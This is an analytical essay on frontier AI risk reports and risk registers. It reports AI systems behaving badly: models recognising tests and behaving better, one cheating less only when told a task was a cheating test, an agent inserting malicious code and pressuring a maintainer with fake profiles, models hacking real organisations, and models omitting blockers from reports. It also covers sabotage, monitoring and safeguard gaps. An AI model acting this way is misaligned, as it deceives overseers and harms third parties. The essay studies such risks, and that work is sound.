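METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. The reviewers read an unredacted copy and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. They accepted the second and fourth claims and mostly accepted the first, but were uncertain about the third.

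METR's two major objections were that Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of the tests and behaved better because of it, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It noted that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its conclusion. A company that doesn't specify this can dismiss each new lapse as minor.

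METR's confidence came partly from the weeks Opus 4.6 had already spent in public use without a major incident. That is decent evidence that the model couldn't do anything spectacular, but weaker evidence about sabotage, since a model that quietly spoiled a piece of safety research wouldn't cause a public incident.

METR was harsher about Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research. In its original review, METR (2026) found that this section of the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's older tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

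METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the problems with this survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely".
- Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, which may have put some pressure on them to lower it, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure.
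- One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.
- The survey's wording referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research also left a gap, because a model could speed up research enormously without doing all of it. If AI did the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without explaining why.

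METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, so it wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that assumed the correction. The second drops the complaint about the miscount and a minor related one, but keeps the criticisms of the survey's design and of the reasoning. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on the original evidence alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been public for months with no credible reports of it automating a risky field of science.

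METR thought Anthropic was right, but mostly for reasons that Anthropic hadn't given. This kind of review worked because outsiders could use Opus 4.6, and it would not work for a model that is never released outside the company.

### How the August estimate works

Anthropic's next full report, published on 14 August 2026, covers such a model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and uses only internally. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and notes that it hadn't been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release.

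For automated research, Anthropic now had better evidence than a survey. It tested whether models could find the cause of problems that its own staff had already solved. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, and that Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. METR had found that the sabotage report lacked this kind of threshold, which lets anyone see how far away models are and whether a new one has crossed it.

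Anthropic also rebuilt its argument about misalignment. It now defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. The computation counts if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains the model on, and if it could affect the output. A model that schemes and then gives a harmless answer can therefore be misaligned. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

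risk = chance that it exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop

This is close to the residual risk in an ordinary register. Anthropic reached these judgements:

| Type of misalignment | Before safeguards | Would safeguards stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, appearing in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
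| Unknown, appearing only in some situations | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

Most of the table depends on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to misbehave without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. It treats the lack of evidence for serious misalignment as evidence against it, which is reasonable only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment.

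Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its inputs. He also disagrees with the second row. If a model were misaligned in many situations without Anthropic knowing, Anthropic's checks would already have failed, so it would be odd to count on them to limit the damage. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance of such misalignment, it would do $10 trillion of harm, and safeguards would stop 90% of that harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the safeguards fail whenever the misalignment stays hidden, the expected harm is $100 billion.

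### Why the rating went up

Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had created uncertainty. It didn't think the arguments for the earlier rating had become much weaker, and wrote that they "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs that summer and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real organisations. A letter from the office of US Representative Greg Casar (2026) describes another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August. In one of the institute's tests, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer.

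These incidents caused no catastrophe, and cyberattacks weren't among the threats that Anthropic's report rated. But the incidents bear on the argument about misalignment, which assumes that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic didn't notice the three incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered whether it could confirm there were no others.

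Anthropic was probably right to raise the rating from "very low", though The Next Web reports that senior staff argued on both sides. A company that wanted only to look safe could have kept the old rating and cited its own arguments.

### Eleven months without the filters

The error with the most practical consequences was in the entry for biological weapons. In February, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its safeguards. These programs scan conversations as they happen and block those that could help someone build a weapon. But from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models.

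According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without checks that could have stopped someone with dangerous intentions. The setting that turned off the blocking also kept the conversations out of Anthropic's review systems, so the gap did not appear in the usual reports.

Anthropic then used one of its models to search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it now rates the February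 risk as "low" instead of "very low".

The classifiers in the February entry existed and ran on other traffic, so the entry wasn't false. Anthropic had also paid outsiders to find ways past them. That kind of test only measures how well a classifier works where it is switched on, so it can't reveal that the classifier is switched off somewhere else. Anthropic admits that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

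A small gap in coverage can matter more than a weakness in the safeguard itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier misses 1% of the dangerous requests it checks, and 5% of all requests never reach it. About 6% of dangerous requests then get through, six times the rate measured in testing. The true figure would be higher if people who mean harm look for the unprotected route, as they may.

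A register entry that reads "classifiers: in place" hides this problem. A better entry would state which traffic the classifiers cover, who last confirmed they were running, and when.

The August report contains other examples of the same mistake. Anthropic tries to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving AI out of its training data, but Mowshowitz quotes its admission that the filters were misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. It also tries not to let a model's written reasoning influence its training rewards, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic thought it had fixed nearly all such leaks, then found more, which affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. In both cases, someone at Anthropic could honestly have recorded a safeguard as in place when it wasn't fully working.

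### A company that publishes its own failure

General Motors trained its engineers to avoid words such as "dangerous", but Anthropic published an account of its broken safeguard, including how many people were involved, then corrected its earlier rating. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. These disclosures are strong evidence that fear of lawsuits doesn't always keep such failures out of documents. Anthropic says it disclosed them partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

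The law may have helped. California forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would have taken a risk by leaving a rating uncorrected once it knew of the error. Anthropic was also about ten weeks from publishing a prospectus, and a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to disclose problems before investors find them.

It is hard to know how much Anthropic left out. Mowshowitz was pleased that it had revealed so much and thought the mistakes were no worse than he would have expected, provided it wasn't holding back the worst of them. At least one incident is missing because Anthropic redacted it in full. The gap in the classifiers was also a relatively easy failure to publish, because a search found no sign that anyone had misused it. Nobody outside the company knows whether Anthropic would have been as open about a gap that a terrorist had used.

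No outside organisation reviewed the August report as a whole. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a risk report, but the trust didn't ask for one. The August report therefore had less outside scrutiny than the pilot, even though it gave higher ratings and covered the most capable model.

Anthropic instead asked Mythos 5 to review the draft and gave it access to internal documents, messages and code. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, the review described the misalignment section as largely faithful to what the company knew but criticised part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also said Anthropic could have published a general description of the redacted incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without making all the changes they implied.

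Mythos 5's review was useful as a check for omissions, and the model evidently didn't approve everything. But the review can't settle whether Mythos 5 is trustworthy, because a misaligned model that was good at hiding its misalignment could have written the same one.

### Tests that models recognise

All these ratings rely heavily on tests of how models behave, and models increasingly suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also describes more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

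The 96% figure needs careful reading, because a model that considers whether it is in a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is. It may also suspect a test during real work, in which case it can't tell the two apart and has less opportunity to behave differently. In an earlier study by the institute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI lab. They examined whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether the models could distinguish a test from real use.

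An experiment in Anthropic's August report gives more direct evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores, which made it more likely to cheat. They then gave it coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. When they presented the tasks as a test for cheating, the model cheated much less, and it often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour in the test. The same description made no significant difference before this training, when the model was less likely to cheat.

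*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this is a limit of behavioural testing in general. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by observing it, but they can't prove that a model has no hidden goal, because a model that hides its goal throughout the test produces the same record as one that never had it. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim can still be true. METR, for example, thought Anthropic's rating for automated research was correct.

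They are right that such tests can't give proof, but a risk report needs only a probability. In the earlier example, a developer saw a 10% chance of dangerous misalignment. A pass lowered that chance to about 1% if misaligned models never recognised the test, and left it unchanged if they always did. If half of them recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance to about 6%. The test is still worth running, but the developer can't calculate how much a pass lowers the chance without knowing how often a misaligned model would recognise the test.

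Examining a model's internal activity could help. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which simple measurements of that activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. They don't think such methods are mature enough to solve the problem alone, and outside evaluators usually lack the access needed to use them. Anthropic has that access and included some exploratory work of this kind in its February report.

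### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish a lot about individual models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra had. In two tests, however, the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Google DeepMind has published reports that compare a new model's test results with the capability levels in the company's framework, including one for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

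These documents mostly describe what one model can do and how it behaved in tests, whereas Anthropic estimates the catastrophic risk from everything it runs, including the chance that its safeguards fail. When Anthropic published its pilot, Bowman and colleagues knew of no similar document from another frontier developer. In August 2026, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards.

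The difference matters most for unreleased models. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was one, and a document published at a product's launch comes too late to warn anyone about such a model. Anthropic's reports do cover internal models, but the August report's information was a month old at publication, and the pilot's evidence was about two months old.

Anthropic's published risk assessment is more complete than OpenAI's, but that doesn't show that Anthropic manages the risk better. OpenAI's threshold more clearly affected what the company did. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training when it couldn't rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold. That month, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly.

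### Ratings without numbers

Anthropic doesn't define "low" or "very low" as a probability, so two readers could both agree with it that a risk is "low" and mean very different things. One might mean a 1-in-100 chance each year and the other a 1-in-100,000 chance. For a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm, the expected loss is $100 billion a year on the first reading and $100 million on the second.

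The ratings also vary within the reports. Anthropic's February summary rates the risk from automated research as "very low", but in a passage METR quotes from the same report, the rating is "low". METR was uncertain whether Anthropic's evidence justified "low" but agreed with "very low" based on other evidence. In August, Anthropic rated the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned as "low", but suggested that its arguments might still support "very low" overall. Mowshowitz notes that this makes little sense, because the overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would be inclined to call the risk "medium", but without definitions, no one can show that he or Anthropic is wrong.

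There is a fair case for describing risk in words rather than numbers, because a figure such as 0.03% would look more exact than it was. But Anthropic gives rough numbers in one part of the August report. For a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19, it estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or it escapes. According to Mowshowitz, the resulting estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

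The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, which shows how little anyone knows and makes the range more informative than a single word. Anthropic calls the whole sequence "highly unlikely", but a risk described that way can still carry large expected damage. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A 1-in-50 chance per decade is about 0.2% a year, and Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, so the expected damage would be at least twice as high. These figures describe the whole threat, and Anthropic's models may account for only a small part of it.

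### Whether a report has changed a decision

The evidence that a report changed something is strongest for the pilot. Bowman and colleagues write that the drafting and reviews led them to revise their account of the threats substantially and supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models, including work to make a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully what it is doing. These changes were real, but none of them delayed or cancelled a model.

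In its February report, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society, partly because this work kept the company in a position to do useful things. That reasoning could justify almost any level of risk unless Anthropic also said how much risk would be too much.

By August, Anthropic was reviewing new models before its own staff used them widely. It first gave Model 2 a limited trial in places with better controls. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but it probably came from the company's wider safety process rather than from a rating in a report. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, which Mowshowitz suggests may be too dangerous to sell or may just be specialised for internal work. Anthropic would have an equally good commercial reason to keep the model in-house if it helped the company build its next models faster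 than its competitors.

Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. The company then changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, saying that this better matched the danger. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says in its August report that its models may give such attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same finding could have required Anthropic to act.

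## Registers and arguments built around harm to outsiders

Anthropic had never set a numerical limit on risk, so when it reworded its weapons threshold, nobody could object that the risk now exceeded the limit. Several designs try to fix this kind of problem. Some add a limit on harm to the public to the register itself, and others replace the register row with a chain of estimates or a full argument. California has enforced one such design for years, but for power lines and gas pipes rather than AI.

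### A register with a limit in it

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a register for AI developers that depends on a risk tolerance. They define it as the total risk from AI that society will accept, which has nothing to do with how much the company can afford to lose. They think regulators should set it, as the US aviation regulator does for aircraft, and that developers should write down their own until then. The register has six fields for each risk:

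| Field | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | The person responsible for managing the risk |
| Risk level | Inherent and residual risk for the company's riskiest model |
| Key risk indicators | Measurements that stand in for the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks |
| Mitigation status and key control indicators | The safeguards and how well they work, such as how often users get past them |
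| Mapping | The safeguards required at each level of danger, and the residual risk to expect |
| Action plan | Next steps, with deadlines, people and money |

Ordinary registers lack this mapping. NIST's template has a space for the response to a risk but doesn't specify how good the response must be. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of protection against theft. That protection is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The developer's risk tolerance and the measured danger together determine the minimum safeguard. If the developer can't meet that minimum, it stops development until it can.

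Nobody can yet do this calculation well. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to link a test score to a probability of damage, and that as of early 2025 nobody had shown how to give strong assurance that a dangerous language model would behave safely.

Their rule for what goes on the list is useful even without the numbers. A developer may leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and must record why. Loss of control would be hard to leave out under this rule, because scientists disagree about it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* keeps only risks supported by research or case studies, so under its rule the same disagreement could be a reason to drop loss of control.

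Campos and colleagues also want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when they have no launch date to protect. SaferAI, whose staff led this proposal, gave every developer a low score for risk tolerance in December 2025, so none was using the whole design by then.

Ziosi and colleagues propose that registers also record the scope and assumptions behind each risk, the method used to identify it, and every change to the entry. NIST's template already keeps assumptions in a linked record. A full change history would also preserve the original entry if a manager lowered a rating or replaced "deceived its testers" with a blander phrase.

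The baseline may be the most important assumption to record. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers increasingly report marginal risk, meaning the extra risk relative to a baseline, but that they use different baselines, including human performance, a competitor's model, or their own previous model. If each of ten successive models were 10% riskier than the one before, every entry could truthfully describe a small increase, but the last model would be about 2.6 times as risky as the one the company started with.

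### Utilities that have to count deaths

In September 2010 a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. The California Public Utilities Commission, which controls what the state's large energy utilities charge, later tied their budgets to risk. Before each major request for higher rates, a utility must now report on its worst safety risks and the cost of reducing them.

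The method that the commission approved in December 2018 starts with the company's ordinary enterprise risk register. The utility gives each risk a safety score and analyses in depth at least the top 40% of those that score above zero. It multiplies the likelihood of each event by a weighted sum of the consequences, in which safety must have at least 40% of the weight. For uncertain consequences it uses averages, percentiles or a full probability distribution, which also lets analysts work out how bad the extreme cases could be. The commission had already told utilities in 2016 to leave shareholders' financial interests out of these models, which removes much of the company's legal exposure from the score.

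PG&E's 2020 filing used these ranges and weights:

| Consequence of one event | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0 to 100 deaths, with a serious injury counted as a quarter of a death | 50% |
| Electric reliability | 0 to 4 billion customer-minutes without power | 20% |
| Gas reliability | 0 to 750,000 customers cut off | 5% |
| Financial | $0 to $5 billion | 25% |

On a linear scale, an explosion that killed ten people and did $500 million of damage would get 5 points for safety and 2.5 for financial damage. PG&E used a nonlinear scale, on which one disaster that killed 100 people counted for far more than 100 accidents that killed one person each.

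The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, objected to the curve and to the value the weights put on a life. Even with a linear scale in place of the curve, one death would score half a point, the same as $100 million of damage. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.6 million that year. Customers pay for overvalued safety through their bills. In December 2022 the commission replaced the points with a cost-benefit method in dollars, which makes the value of a life explicit.

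These comparisons have affected budgets. PG&E wanted to bury about 2,000 miles of power lines by 2026 to prevent wildfires. Critics argued that insulated wires would remove more risk per dollar, and in November 2023 the commission approved burying 1,230 miles of lines and installing insulated wire on another 778.

The method didn't prevent PG&E's worst disaster. The company included wildfire in its first report under the new rules, in November 2017. Less than a year later, its equipment started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing wildfire claims it thought could exceed $30 billion. The process was too slow to have helped, because the 2017 report was meant to inform a budget that began in 2020. An AI developer may release several models between such a report and the start of the budget it informs.

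The incentives also differ. Customers of California's utilities pay for approved safety work, and the utilities earn a return on the equipment they build, so a utility may prefer the expensive repair. An AI developer that delays a model bears the cost of the delay. Applying California's approach to AI would therefore require a regulator with similar power over developers, and a safety scale that extends well beyond 100 deaths.

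### Lists of harm to the public

Registers outside a company's control can also record harm to the public. Chakravorti built his Register of AI Risks & Remedies in a research collaboration with Oxfam. Its 103 entries come from investigations, court proceedings, media and technical reports. The register ranks them by severity, identifies who was harmed, and assesses how ready the remedies are. His examples of people missing from Anthropic's prospectus include someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content.

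The "Public Risk Statement" that he wants Anthropic to file would cover such harms. He bases the proposal on Delaware law, which requires public benefit corporations like Anthropic to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. He thinks Anthropic's reports so far describe effort, not results. In the new statement, Anthropic would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it, which would be more useful than what most risk factors tell readers.

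But a register built from court cases and press reports will mostly contain harms that have already happened, so it is a poor source for identifying unprecedented catastrophes. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks into a public database. The database draws on what researchers have predicted as well as what has gone wrong, so a developer can use it to check for omissions, but not to determine how likely any of those risks is for a particular model.

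### Building a probability from parts

Meltdowns are too rare for nuclear engineers to calculate their frequency from past accidents alone, so they use probabilistic risk assessment. They break an accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply those probabilities. An event tree works forward from a first failure, such as a broken pipe, to its possible outcomes. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

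*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a workbook for AI systems. Assessors go through a system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could damage. They imagine each one at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and look for harms that would become possible. They consider harm from incompetence, such as a wrong diagnosis, and harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wanted. Ordinary accuracy tests are much better at finding the first kind, and harm from misalignment can easily be the second.

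The assessors then write a chain of events and estimate it step by step. A simple chain for misuse would multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Severity has six levels, up to a global catastrophe. Likelihood has nine levels, from above 1 in 10 to below 1 in a trillion. Ordinary risk matrices rank catastrophes poorly because they give very different risks the same rating, and these wider scales avoid much of that problem.

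Team members make their estimates separately, compare their reasons where they differ widely, and use the highest estimate that remains. The workbook's report card shows the highest risk level for each part of the system, so a dozen mild scenarios can't lower the rating set by a severe one. However, taking the maximum doesn't account for how risks add up. If twenty independent scenarios each have a 1-in-1,000 chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 50, but the report card would rate them the same as one scenario. A separate grid counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

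The original method also suits AI poorly. A power station has pumps and valves with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into such parts, and an AI system may get around a safeguard in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic. They accept less precision in exchange for broader coverage, which they call "a mediocre answer to the right question". The version they describe was an early spreadsheet in its first user tests, and experts who reviewed the method wanted assessors to do calibration exercises before using it.

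### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to operate the system. It starts with a claim, such as "this model can't cause a catastrophe through sabotage inside the company", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Anthropic's four-part argument about Opus 4.6 had roughly this structure.

Other industries have used safety cases for decades. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain began requiring offshore operators to have a safety case accepted by a regulator before operating an installation. This legal requirement gives a safety case an authority that a register rarely has.

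Wisakanto and colleagues identify two weaknesses in such arguments when they concern advanced AI. A company that wants a convincing argument may define the setting too narrowly, for example by covering use of a model by customers but not by contractors. The argument can also fail if one claim is false. For example, much of Anthropic's August argument would fail if the company's models had strong covert capabilities.

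The Royal Air Force's loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft is the clearest warning that a safety case can fail to prevent a disaster. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and that a careful one would have prevented the loss.

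BAE Systems, which wrote the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork.

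AI developers could make the same mistake much faster. METR reasonably counted Opus 4.6's uneventful weeks in public use as one piece of evidence among several, but people were also reassured about the Nimrod because nothing had happened yet. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents and suggested calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of trying to prove there was none.

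### How the designs do on the five tests

The five tests for whether a register takes catastrophe seriously give these results:

| Design | Is the catastrophe listed? | Do outsiders' losses count? | Does the scale reach far enough? | Does someone have authority to act? | Has it changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register with a risk tolerance | Yes, unless scientists agree it is negligible | Yes | Yes, if the tolerance covers mass death | Yes, a senior manager | No known case, as nobody has adopted the full design |
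| California's utility reports | Yes, for fires and explosions | Yes | Not for AI, as PG&E's range ended at 100 deaths | Yes, the commission controls the money | Yes, on burying power lines |
| Chakravorti's public register | Rarely, as it relies on documented cases | Yes | Unclear for events with no precedent | No | No known case |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Yes, if the assessors think of it | Yes | Yes | No, it only informs whoever decides | No known case, as it was still in early testing in 2025 |
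| Safety case | Only if it falls within the stated scope | Yes | Yes, if the argument covers it | Yes, where a regulator must accept it | It can stop an oil platform from operating, but has no such record for AI |

Only California's rules have both counted deaths outside the company and visibly changed how money was spent, but they don't cover AI. The closest AI equivalent is OpenAI's pause over Astra, which wasn't based on an estimate of how many people might die.

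### A misalignment entry worked through

The designs can be combined, as in the following entry, which uses a probability chain to fill in the register that Campos and colleagues propose. All its numbers are invented. In the entry, a misaligned model used inside the company that built it causes a catastrophe that kills at least a million people. The developer tolerates a 1 in 100,000 chance of this a year.

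| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous goal and acts on it during the year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Monitoring fails to stop it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| What it does leads to the catastrophe | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| All three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. This matters most for monitoring, because a model with a hidden goal may be unusually good at avoiding detection. Basing the second row on a monitor's record of catching ordinary, clumsy misbehaviour would make that estimate too optimistic.

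| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of internal deployment, who can withdraw the model's access |
| Inherent risk, without monitoring | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a year |
| Residual risk, with monitoring | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Risk indicator | How often the model attempts sabotage in tests |
| Control indicator | Share of sabotage attempts that monitoring misses, now thought to be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
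| Required control | No more than 1 in 1,000 missed |
| Scope | All use inside the company, including by contractors, measured as total risk and not compared with rivals |
| Status | Over tolerance |

The low estimate is a tenth of the tolerance, and the high estimate is 100 times it. A developer that recorded only the low estimate would not have to act, so it needs to decide in advance which estimate to compare with the tolerance.

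There is a good argument for using the high end of the range. If the developer thinks there is even a 1% chance that the true risk is 1 in 1,000, that possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the average risk, which equals the whole tolerance. If it considers all parts of the range equally plausible on a logarithmic scale, the average risk is about 1 in 6,900, or 14 times the tolerance. Even the middle of that scale, about 1 in 32,000, would put the entry over the tolerance.

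At the high end, the risk without monitoring is 1 in 100. To reduce it to 1 in 100,000, monitoring must miss no more than one attempt in 1,000.

The entry should then require the owner to immediately take the model off the work where sabotage would do the most damage, such as training its successor, running safety research or maintaining the monitoring system. Nobody should release the model or give it wider access. Under the rule Campos and colleagues propose, further development also stops until the control is good enough. Buying insurance can't close the entry, because it wouldn't protect anyone from the harm.

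The action plan has to include a way for the company to get back under the limit. To show with 95% confidence that monitoring misses no more than one attempt in 1,000, testers would need to plant about 3,000 realistic sabotage attempts, and the monitoring would have to catch every one. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of sabotage the testers had thought of. The company could instead combine two measures, for example by improving monitoring so that it misses a tenth as many attempts and restricting the model's access so that successful sabotage is a tenth as likely to end in catastrophe. Together these would cut the risk a hundredfold, but only if no single failure could defeat both.

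The company's leaders might decide to continue anyway, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. The change history that Ziosi and colleagues want would then record who accepted a risk that might be 100 times the limit, and why. Few executives would want to sign such an entry, which is part of its value. Their lawyers would object even more strongly, so a company may never write one without some protection for honest records.

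### Whether the numbers are only guesses

The obvious objection, which is largely true, is that nobody knows whether the chance of a hidden dangerous goal is 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or something else. Multiplying three estimates this poor doesn't produce a good one. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, point out that historical evidence is limited, models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests doesn't always predict what they do in use.

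Even without an estimate, the company still has to decide whether to use the model. Régis and colleagues make a similar point about governments, which may have to act on weak evidence because conclusive evidence could arrive too late to prevent the harm. A rough range is enough for some decisions. In the worked entry, the developer doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000, because both are over the limit.

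Writing down the steps also shows people what they disagree about. Two engineers whose final estimates differ by a factor of a thousand may find that they agree about the model's goals and disagree only about the monitoring, which they can test.

The space shuttle illustrates both the benefits and the danger. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the investigating commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one, but it lost two in 135 flights.

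That range was as wide as the one in the misalignment entry, and the engineers' guesses were far better than the managers'. So guesses can be informative, but the people with the most reason to launch may supply the lowest ones. A fixed tolerance makes this worse, because a manager who wants to release a model can see exactly how low the estimate has to be. Conversely, anyone could block a project by insisting on an extremely high upper estimate. The entry should therefore justify both ends of the range and specify what evidence would change them, and it also matters who reviews it.

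Some precautions don't depend much on the probability of harm. Régis and colleagues describe a guide for policymakers that recommends making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm can spread, and staying able to adapt as evidence improves. A developer could apply the same idea by practising how to shut down a model that is running on thousands of machines. The drill would be worth doing if the probability were 1 in 1,000, and it probably takes little enough effort to justify at 1 in 1,000,000.

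## Independent checks and protection for candid reporting

An executive who wants to launch a model has a reason to understate its risk, so someone who doesn't work for that executive should check the estimate. But an auditor can't check a danger that was never recorded, and engineers who fear being sued or fired have a reason to leave dangers out. Other industries have tried to prevent such omissions by protecting people who report honestly.

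Three groups could check an AI developer's records: its internal auditors, an outside firm that audits it every year, and evaluators from another organisation who work in its offices.

| | Internal auditors | Yearly outside audit | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
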